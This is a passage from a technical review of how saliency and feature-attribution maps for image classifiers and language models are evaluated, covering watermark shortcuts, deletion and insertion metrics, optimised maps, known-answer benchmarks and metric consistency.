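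In a second study, 200 people rated models with or without a warning about possible spurious signals. For a model that relied on one, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had the warning. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had the warning and used TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation in that setting. For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites work by Bastings and colleagues in which the success of each attribution method depended on the type of shortcut and the method's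 settings.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The study by Clark and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is a more controlled version of this comparison. They used 9,600 photographs and trained 25 networks for each of the three watermark arrangements, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They then computed maps for every network on the same test photographs, with and without the watermark. The relative importance of the watermark is the average absolute attribution of its pixels divided by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the watermark gets no special emphasis.

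The table gives the AUROC on three test sets. The last two columns give the relative importance of the watermark in watermarked cat pictures for two of the five attribution methods. LRP-αβ is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Watermark in training | AUROC, mostly on dogs | AUROC, half of each class | AUROC, no watermark | Integrated gradients | LRP-αβ |
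|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| Half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.44 | 3.18 |

The networks in the first row learned to rely on the watermark, while those in the second are not misled by it wherever it appears. The importance values in the two rows are close, so this difference in training accounted for at most 3% of the variation. An edge detector gave the watermark 1.79 times the average importance on the same pictures.

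Across all three arrangements, training accounted for 8 to 31% of the variation, mainly because the maps assigned the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one. Some importance is reasonable there, because the watermark did disturb those networks, but it is harder to justify assigning it more than in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

Taking absolute values probably hid a difference between the networks. Those trained without watermarks did worse when the watermark lay mostly on dogs (0.85) than when it lay on half of each class (0.87), which suggests that it pushed their scores towards "cat". In the networks that learned the shortcut, it pushed them towards "dog". A signed map could show these opposite effects, whereas the relative importance gives two similar numbers. Clark and colleagues also did not measure how far the watermark moved the class score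 on each photograph, so we can't tell how much importance a perfectly faithful map would have given it.

### Inverting the colours

Clark and colleagues then trained new networks on the same photographs with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks learned the same shortcut, with the AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.78. But Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and LRP-ε (another variant of layer-wise relevance propagation) now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did too, except for the networks that had never seen a watermark. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution (a variant of the gradient method) still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

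Clark and colleagues infer that most of these methods respond mainly to raw pixel values. The baseline offers a more specific explanation for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. Both used a baseline of zero, which meant black in the first experiment and white in the second. In a linear model, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1 has an attribution of 0.9. After the inversion, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the equivalent weight is −1, so its attribution is −0.1, although the model's output for every picture is unchanged. The attribution changes because it measures the pixel's difference from black in the first experiment and from white in the second.

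This makes the maps correct relative to their baselines, but hardly more useful for finding a watermark. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero also depends on the encoding. In the linear example, deleting the pixel changes the score by 0.9 in one encoding and by 0.1 in the other, so the test would support each map in its own encoding.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures instead of adding a watermark. The networks sorted 30,000 photographs into animals and vehicles. In one version of the dataset, half of the animal pictures were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were brightened. The AUROC of networks trained on that version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer corresponded to the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network was trained. The fifth, deconvolution,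 gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only when brightness had been informative in training, which is the desired behavior.

In other experiments, the model had more influence. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and varied the share of training pictures with a watermark. When a quarter of the pictures had one, the watermark ranked between second and third among 12 image segments on average, although accuracy on watermarked and clean pictures differed by only 3.6 points. As the share grew, the accuracy gap reached 50 points, but the average rank rose only to about 1.5. The maps thus responded to the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy, but gave little indication of how strong it had become. All these networks were trained with an informative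 watermark, so the experiment doesn't test whether an uninformative one would have produced the same maps.

### What deletion tests would add

Clark and colleagues tested attribution methods but did not score the maps with deletion, insertion or any other faithfulness metric, so their results do not show that the maps would have scored well. In the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class, the AUROC was almost the same with and without the watermark, so a map that ranked it first would probably have had a poor deletion score on average. For the networks that learned the shortcut, the same ranking could have scored well. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* also avoided deletion on its planted backgrounds, and instead tested whether maps change in step with known changes to the model or its training.

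Deletion is difficult to apply to a planted watermark for two reasons. First, blacking out exactly the watermark's pixels leaves a hole of the same shape, which the network may still recognise. Second, the absence of a shortcut can also affect predictions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to tell cars from cats, with a small white square in the top left corner of every car picture. On pictures without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time and the gradient map 56%. The corner contained nothing visually striking, so these maps must have reflected something the network had learned.

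If the missing square is part of the reason for answering "cat", a map that highlights the corner is correct. But replacing the corner with black leaves the square missing, so the "cat" score may not fall, and the corner would then score as unimportant on the deletion test. The spurious score instead adds the square, which would expose the dependence.

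## What explanations look like when they are optimised for the score

Most studies of faithfulness metrics score maps from existing attribution methods. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, call this circular, because researchers judge the methods by the metric and then judge the metric by how it ranks the methods. In their tests, changing the baseline altered the deletion curves completely for gradient maps but much less for Grad-CAM, so a study could conclude that the baseline matters a lot or only a little, depending on the method it used. They instead searched for the deletion order with the best possible score, which shows directly what the metric rewards.

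### Searching for the best order

Since only the order of the features matters, trying every order would find the best one. Wang and Wang prove that finding the best order is NP-hard by relating it to the travelling salesman problem. With more than a handful of features, researchers have to approximate it.

Greedy search deletes the feature whose removal lowers the score most, then repeats this with the remaining features. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. A photograph cut into 196 patches takes about 19,000 runs, and a 224 × 224 photograph searched pixel by pixel takes 1.26 billion.

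Greedy search finds the best order if the features' contributions simply add up, but it can fail if they interact. Suppose a "wolf" score is 4 if either of two patches of snow is visible, plus 1 for each of two visible ears. Removing only one patch of snow doesn't change the score, so greedy search deletes the ears first and gets scores of 6, 5, 4, 4, 0. Deleting the snow first gives 6, 6, 2, 1, 0, which has a smaller area under the curve.

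*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which Edin and colleagues later used to normalise scores. Keeping the three best partial orders at each step would be enough to find the better order here. Wang and Wang use simulated annealing, which starts from a complete order and repeatedly swaps two features, sometimes accepting a worse order to avoid getting stuck. Even their greedy version scored significantly better than every existing attribution method they tried.

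### Making the ranking smooth

Search is slow, and gradient-based optimisation needs a score that changes smoothly. But a small change in an attribution value usually leaves the order of the features unchanged, so the score stays the same until two features swap places.

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. To delete the top s features, they set a threshold t halfway between the s-th highest attribution and the next one. They then replace each feature, with attribution φ, to the degree:

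r = 1 / (1 + e^(−T(φ − t)))

With attributions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, s = 1 and T = 10, the threshold is 0.75 and the three features are 82%, 18% and 0.15% deleted. Raising the second attribution slightly now deletes slightly more of that feature, which gives the optimiser a gradient to use.

Yoshikawa and Iwata used this to fine-tune the classifier without changing the attribution methods. Insertion and deletion scores improved on all their datasets while accuracy stayed high. Changing the model being explained can therefore improve the score.

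### A high insertion score by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the map itself, one image at a time. They learn five nested masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image. Each mask value lies between 0 and 1 and blends a pixel with the baseline. For each mask they minimise:

−(class logit of the blended image) + β · |area kept − area allowed|

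They start with the smallest mask and only add to it, so each mask contains the previous one. They average the five masks to get the attribution map, then score it with the ordinary insertion and deletion tests. The table gives results for ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns are checks explained below.

| Map | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ | Score surviving without usual channels (ρ) | Classes produced from a black image |
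|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 | |
| Optimised, no constraint | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| Optimised, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, relaxed filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

Eight of the eleven standard methods had insertion areas between 0.480 and 0.566. Unconstrained optimisation gained 0.283 over the best of them, more than three times the spread among those eight. However, its deletion area was the worst in the comparison, and its maps were badly fragmented. On VGG16, the largest connected region among the top-ranked fifth of pixels contained only 2.4% of those pixels, compared with 76% for maps made with the strict filter.

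Zhang and McMillan then switched off channels (internal feature detectors) in the last block before the classification layer. For each clean photograph, they switched off whichever channel lowered the class probability most, and repeated this until the probability had halved. They reran the insertion test with those channels off and used ρ for the share of the original insertion area that remained. For the unconstrained maps, 82% remained on ResNet50 and 79% on VGG16. For all the other maps on ResNet50, between 34 and 46% remained. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 hardly changed any method's score.

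Zhang and McMillan conclude that the model classifies the partly covered images correctly by a different internal route, which they call pathway rerouting. The 82% figure is an average share of the score, so it doesn't measure how many images were rerouted. They set no threshold for counting an image as rerouted.

A high ρ could also arise because the optimiser maximises the logit, and probabilities barely respond when a logit is already very high. In a two-class model, lowering a logit of 2 by 2.24 halves the probability from 0.88 to 0.44. The same reduction from a logit of 5 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.94, so ρ would be 0.95 even if the network used exactly the same channels. The internal activations did move much further from their clean values than with any other map (a mean squared difference of 1.49, against 0.82 at most), but this could also happen if the optimised image activated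 the usual channels more strongly. That would affect the direction of the activations less, and integrated gradients changed the direction more than the unconstrained maps did.

The black-image test leaves less room for other explanations. Zhang and McMillan gave the optimiser an entirely black picture and asked for each ImageNet class in turn, except the one the network already predicted. The mask could draw a pattern by blending black with a second plain colour. Across six networks, this made the network predict the requested class for 93 to 100% of the classes. As with label leakage, the evidence for the class came from the shape of the mask, since the picture contained none. The ordinary insertion test does not allow partial blending, so the result shows that the optimiser can create such evidence, but not how much of the 0.849 score it gained this way.

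Researchers had worried about such patterns for years. The test comes from FGVis, a mask-optimising method that Wagner and colleagues published in 2019. FGVis also blocks updates that would take an internal activation outside the range between zero and its value on the clean input. Extremal Perturbation, from the same year, optimises smooth masks of a fixed area. Zhang and McMillan note that, without these extra constraints, both methods would maximise only the class score, as the unconstrained optimiser does.

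Their own correction, ClipGrad, compares each internal activation with its value on the clean photograph during optimisation. The strict version blocks any update that would push the activation further from that value. The relaxed version only blocks updates that would raise units that were off in the clean photograph. Both versions still have a higher insertion area than any standard method on ResNet50, bring ρ back to the usual range and almost never produce a class from a black image.

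The checks can give conflicting results. A third version of the filter had an unremarkable ρ of 0.42 on VGG16 but produced 95% of the requested classes from a black image. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, the unconstrained maps had a ρ of 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 of AttnLRP, an established method. A benchmark that included only one of these checks could therefore miss the problem.

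### Networks trained to rank pixels

Optimising a map separately for each image gives the optimiser a lot of freedom to tailor a pattern to that image. Two 2026 papers instead train a network that produces a map in a single pass, which makes such tailoring harder.

Schinagl and colleagues published theirs, called AHA, in April. To make sorting smooth, they compare each region's attribution with a series of evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. They then add random noise and repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table, which gives how strongly each region holds each rank. Summing each region's values over the first k ranks gives a soft version of the top-k mask. They warn that optimising individual pixels would let the network exploit fine-grained weaknesses of the classifier, so they rank square regions at least 8 pixels wide, vary the grid at random and penalise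 isolated peaks.

The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS removes groups of patches and measures the effect, while MDA optimises the order of patches separately for each image. The refined version of AHA takes three further optimisation steps on the image being explained.

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blur |
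|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 |
| MDA | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 |
| TIS | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| AHA | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 |
| AHA, refined | 0.493 | 0.518 | 0.571 |

The methods rank in the same order for all three baselines. Without refinement, AHA came second to TIS, which does not optimise the metric. AHA also did well on ROAD, which replaces pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours rather than with a blank or blurred image. It scored 0.555 there without refinement, against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA had a much better deletion area than Grad-CAM but a worse insertion area, even after refinement (0.608 against 0.627).

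Unlike the fragmented maps, AHA's maps follow the edges of objects closely. In a photograph that the classifier wrongly labelled a can opener, they highlight the bottle caps. AHA processes the photograph with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Schinagl and colleagues left unchanged, so the sharp outlines may owe more to DINOv3 than to the classifier. An AHA network trained to explain a related classifier, ViT-B/32, still scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for the network trained on ViT-B/16. Schinagl and colleagues count this as a strength, since accurate classifiers probably rely on similar parts of an object. It also means that a network can achieve most of the score without being trained on the classifier it explains.

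In October, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* introduced Ra-NEM, which computes attributions from the classifier's internal features. During training, it adds random noise to the attributions and keeps the k highest-scoring features, with k chosen at random. The classifier runs with a hard cutoff, but the gradient is calculated as if the cutoff were gradual. The scores below are the area under the insertion curve with a blurred baseline minus the area under the deletion curve with a zero baseline, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

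| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first of nine methods on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt and first of eight on ViT, but fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on ViT were not statistically significant at the paper's threshold. The paper suggests that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a map without testing the map on the image.

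The main version of Ra-NEM was trained on zeros, blur and noise, so its good scores under all three are weak evidence of how it would do on new baselines. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment on ConvNeXt, where a version trained only on noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses blur and zeros, and the version trained on all three scored 0.468. So what Ra-NEM learned from noise carried over to blur and zeros.

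Ra-NEM's maps are finer than those of RISE or Grad-CAM. For a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft and the outline of the head, from which the paper infers that the classifier does not need most of the head. That may be right, but a mask that keeps only an outline also draws a hammer on the blank background. The classifier might respond to that drawing differently from how it responds to the original photograph, and the map and its score would not reveal this.

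### Faithful maps or exploited tests

Wang and Wang treat the feature order with the best score as the features' exact importance under deletion. They are right by definition if "important" means only this. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that such orders maximise the change in the prediction but "deviate from the intent of explainability", which is to reflect how the model behaves.

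Zhang and McMillan's results support the objection, at least for unconstrained maps scored by insertion. The highlighted pixels produce the class score when pasted onto a plain background, but a pattern that can produce almost any class from a black image is a poor guide to why the network called a particular photograph a husky. The learned rankers are harder to judge because their much smaller leads could reflect either a modest improvement in accuracy or modest exploitation of the score.

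Testing on a new baseline offers limited protection against inflated scores. Zhang and McMillan optimised their maps against random plain colours and scored them against a single fixed one, and the insertion scores were still inflated. A map that exploits one plain background can evidently exploit another. Realistic replacements would be a stricter test, and Zhang and McMillan expect that these or ROAD's neighbour averages might limit rerouting, though they did not try them. AHA's good result on ROAD is therefore stronger evidence in its favour than its results on black, average colour and blur.

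Planting a known feature in the training data gives more direct evidence. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The fine-tuned classifier recognised all sunglasses pictures with the circle. An AHA network trained on the original classifier at first highlighted ordinary features of the pictures, but its highlights moved to the circle within five refinement steps against the fine-tuned classifier.

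This is what a faithful map should do, but the evidence is only example pictures. Clark and colleagues found with watermarks that maps can highlight a striking mark whether or not the classifier has learned to rely on it. Refining the same maps against the original classifier, which never learned the shortcut, would show whether the highlights move to the circle with that classifier too.

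## How the metrics fare against known answers and against each other

In a known-answer benchmark, the evaluator knows in advance which features an explanation should highlight. Planting a white circle on pictures of sunglasses creates a small benchmark of this kind. Some benchmarks fix which features the model uses, and others fix only which features are associated with the target. Highlighting a suppressor, which the model uses but which is not itself associated with the target, is therefore correct in the first type and wrong in the second.

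Such a benchmark could test a faithfulness metric directly, by checking whether the correct map gets a better score than wrong ones. Few studies do this. Most compare the maps from attribution methods with the known answer and never compute a deletion or insertion score. These studies measure how good the methods are, but not whether the metrics would give the better methods better scores.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

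Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model will rely on it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edges both indicated the label. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edges, so a faithful attribution map would have scored lower for leaving out the centre.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with the images Adebayo and colleagues made by pasting birds and dogs onto matching backgrounds. A model trained on those images could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the correct attribution map need not show only the background.

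*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, which requires knowing only where a feature should matter more. Zhou and colleagues object that even this is uncertain, because a model trained to recognise backgrounds may not use an object in its predictions even if that object always appears with one background.

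Their own remedy is to make the original photographs useless for predicting the label:

1. Collect photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are coin flips.
3. Alter every photograph that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark.
4. Train a network, and use it only if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.

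A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5 that is 50%, so a network with accuracy above 95% must be using the alteration. The correct region is the same in both classes, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration (blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermarks), and 70% of the networks passed the accuracy threshold. A correct attribution map should put nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, putting 69% there on average, but the region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

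In a similar test on beer reviews, the only clue to the label was whether the articles were "a" or "the". A model reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

Zhou and colleagues scored only attribution methods. They criticise deletion tests for failing when either of two features is enough, as with the two patches of snow, but did not run such tests on their networks. They also expect a correct map to ignore any feature independent of the label, because relying on it would hurt performance. That reasoning holds for their example, a white border added to random pictures, but not for suppressors, which improve performance.

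### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues went further and set a network's weights by hand, so that its use of each pixel follows from its design. The network counts the pixels of several chosen colours and predicts the most common one. It recognises a colour with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers x and i, this expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

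I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting I₍>N₎ from I₍>N−1₎ gives a unit that responds only to the number N. Three such units, one each for the red, green and blue values, together detect one exact colour. One of the resulting networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

In the correct map, every pixel of the predicted colour counts equally for the prediction, every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the background counts for nothing. For example, with five red pixels and three blue ones, the probability of "red" is 0.88. Replacing a red pixel with the background colour lowers it to 0.73, and replacing a blue one raises it to 0.95. A deletion test that uses the background colour as its baseline would therefore reward the correct map.

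Zhang and colleagues then added channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counter through random connections. These channels imitate how unpredictably trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an evaluator deletes pixels by painting them grey, and each grey pixel adds 2 to the red count. Deleting a red pixel now raises the probability of "red" to 0.95, and deleting a background pixel raises it to 0.98. The test would count the red pixel as evidence against red and the irrelevant background as important.

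Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own simulation that conventional perturbation tests are unreliable. This is the most direct evidence about the metrics from any of these benchmarks. But they built unpredictable behaviour into the network, so the result shows that a deletion test can fail when the right answer is known for certain, but doesn't show how often it fails on trained networks.

### Grading maps by association with the target

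The 64-feature benchmark that Wilming and colleagues built in *Scrutinizing XAI* takes its answers from the target. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and combines three parts:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

Here y is the label, 1 or −1, and ρ is a random disturbance unrelated to it. The signal pattern a has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners of the image, and the disturbance pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The last term, η, is noise correlated between pixels. The right half of the image contains no signal, so any importance assigned there counts as a false positive, even though a good classifier uses the upper right corner as a suppressor.

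Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. They used the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each explanation method separated signal pixels from the rest. Activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were nearly perfect at the strongest signal. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while LIME levelled off at about 0.6.

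The study did not evaluate any faithfulness metric, but two of the methods it tested, permutation importance and a close relative, work much like a deletion test. They also levelled off at about 0.6 and gave the disturbance in the upper right more importance than the pure signal in the lower left, so a deletion score would probably do badly by this standard too. The importance they assigned could still describe what the classifier uses quite accurately.

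PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the most successful methods for single images on this benchmark, produced nearly the same map for every image. In the two-sensor example, a fixed ranking did worse on deletion and insertion than one that varied with the input. PatternNet and PatternAttribution could therefore do worse than other methods on a deletion test with the same classifiers.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the approach to non-linear tasks in *XAI-TRIS*, the benchmark later used to test PatternLocal. Its images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. In the linear task, the class determines which shape appears, always in the same place. In the second task, the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it, and in the third, its position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, an XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the label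 depends on whether they have the same brightness (both bright or both dark) or one is bright and the other dark.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise, photographs, and the smoothed noise that introduces suppressors.

The comparison covered 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of model, along with four maps that ignore the model, including two from edge detectors. One measure was the share of attribution that fell on the correct pixels, and another was how far the attribution would have to move to match them. The maps were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as expected if they highlighted suppressors. No method was best throughout. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods on the XOR task and when the shapes moved.

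XAI-TRIS did not score faithfulness metrics either. Clark and colleagues doubt that such metrics can fully replace known answers, partly because a metric used as an attribution method would highlight suppressors. But an edge detector can get the top score on their benchmark without access to the model, so a high score is not evidence that an attribution map describes the model.

Their answer key for the XOR task also departs from the statistical association property. It counts the pixels of both shapes as correct even though, as in other XOR tasks, no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues allow for this by accepting features that relate to the target "by construction". This is sensible, but it means the benchmark's designers had to decide which features count as correct.

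### Rankings from image to image

Without a known answer, an evaluator can still check whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods for this from psychological testing. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

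An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical across images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues compared gradients, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and SHAP on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The table gives alpha for the four methods under two baselines. The deletion scores cover the first 100 pixels of each image. The metric in the last row changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the class score with the pixel's attribution.

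| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the study, 0.48, came from including an edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods.

Average scores can still be useful when alpha is low. If one method beats another on 60% of images, and its wins and losses are of similar size, an average over 10,000 images would almost certainly favour it. But anyone who used that average to choose a map for a single image would choose the worse-scoring map 40% of the time. Low alpha may also reflect real differences between images, since a method could describe the network better on some than on others. A high alpha would not show that a metric measures faithfulness, since a score that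 ranked the methods alphabetically would also have an alpha of 1.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether images that score well with one attribution method score well with the others. The average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for ordinary deletion, without the edge detector. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats such agreement as desirable, because all the methods explain the same model. But the correlation would also be high if the class score dropped more easily for some images than for others, whichever pixels the evaluator deleted.

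### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Gradient times input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the baseline, when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked highest. With the same baseline, this second procedure is the insertion test run backwards, so the deletion and insertion tests disagree.

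Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like maps give low attributions to large patches of plain colour, and painting these patches with the average colour removes little information. The second is that the class score often had almost no room to rise. SHAP and gradient times input mark some pixels as evidence against the class, and removing these first should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, these methods did better than random.

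The 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues covers one small network, and they present it as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general result. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found a similar conflict on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher meant better, then correlated the insertion and deletion scores across images for each of eight attribution methods. The correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.72. They conclude that the two tests use opposite definitions of a good explanation.

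Differences in the model's confidence could produce this correlation even if all the maps were equally good. Two photographs might both have normalised areas of 0.39 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion, as in the earlier worked example. If their class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the raw deletion areas are 0.35 and 0.20, and the raw insertion areas are 0.55 and 0.31. The first photograph's map then seems better on insertion and worse on deletion.

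Comparing attribution methods avoids this problem, because every method explains the same photographs. The last column below gives rank correlations calculated from the average scores that Vandersmissen and Oramas report for the eight methods. ROAD is the test that fills gaps with neighbour averages.

| Metrics compared | Across images, for each method | Across the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.64 to −0.72 | −0.62 |
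| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.67 to −0.90 | 0.90 |

Deletion and ROAD largely give high scores to the same images, but they rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients came first of the eight methods on deletion and seventh on ROAD. Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest weighing ROAD's sounder theory against the speed of simpler tests that correlate with it. The correlations in the last column suggest that plain deletion is not a safe substitute for ROAD when choosing between methods, though they are rough because they cover only eight methods.

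Insertion and deletion still rank methods differently, so confidence cannot fully explain the disagreement. Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that the texture of the maps also matters. Insertion gives better scores to coarse maps with large smooth regions, while deletion gives better scores to maps made of scattered pixels. They tested this by blurring two of the scattered-pixel maps.

| Map | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ | ROAD ↓ |
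|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 |

Blurring moved SmoothGrad from last to third among the eight methods on ROAD, but it worsened deletion scores, especially for integrated gradients. Song and colleagues had also found that blurring usually improves ROAD scores, so much of the difference between methods may come from texture.

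### Maps that ignore the model

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, scored nine real explanation methods alongside three dummy maps: random noise, an edge detector and a smooth blob in the middle of the image. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

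None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked the dummy explanations badly. Pixel deletion and patch deletion both ranked random noise well with ResNet-50. One metric, which checks whether the class score keeps rising as the evaluator adds features of increasing importance, ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

The center and edge maps may mark pixels that matter, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and image classifiers respond to edges. Neither reason applies to the noise map. Its good deletion scores fit the earlier evidence that scattered replacement pixels can ruin a prediction wherever they fall.

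Stassin and colleagues also compared how the metrics ranked the methods, using Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.8 means that two metrics order 90% of the pairs of methods the same way. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every model and dataset, but two measures of how concentrated a map is always had a tau of at least 0.94. When the same metric was run with different baselines, the tau between its rankings fell below 0.2 in some cases for pixel deletion but stayed above 0.85 for patch deletion.

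Vandersmissen and Oramas had found that changing the baseline or the size of the deleted region hardly mattered, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Their result is compatible with that of Stassin and colleagues, who compared how the methods rank, if the correlations mainly reflect which images score highly.

### Newer models and newer tests

The studies of consistency so far used convolutional networks and either date from before 2025 or give no date. Evidence on transformers and language models supports the same conclusion but comes from different kinds of test. In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues found that black patches nearly eliminated the gap between random and real maps for a transformer, and Huang and Chan found that random attributions outscored several real methods on language models.

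*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values with the effects of steering, an intervention that changes the strength of one feature inside a language model. It examined 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate components. SHAP values had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with importance measured by steering. For a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, SHAP values did not predict the direction of the effect (−0.05), but the probe's own weights predicted it moderately well (0.41).

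Agreement was also higher when steering changed only the last token, the position that the attributions described, than when it changed every token. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the correlation was statistically significant only when steering was limited to the last token. The same attributions can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the test changes only the position they describe.

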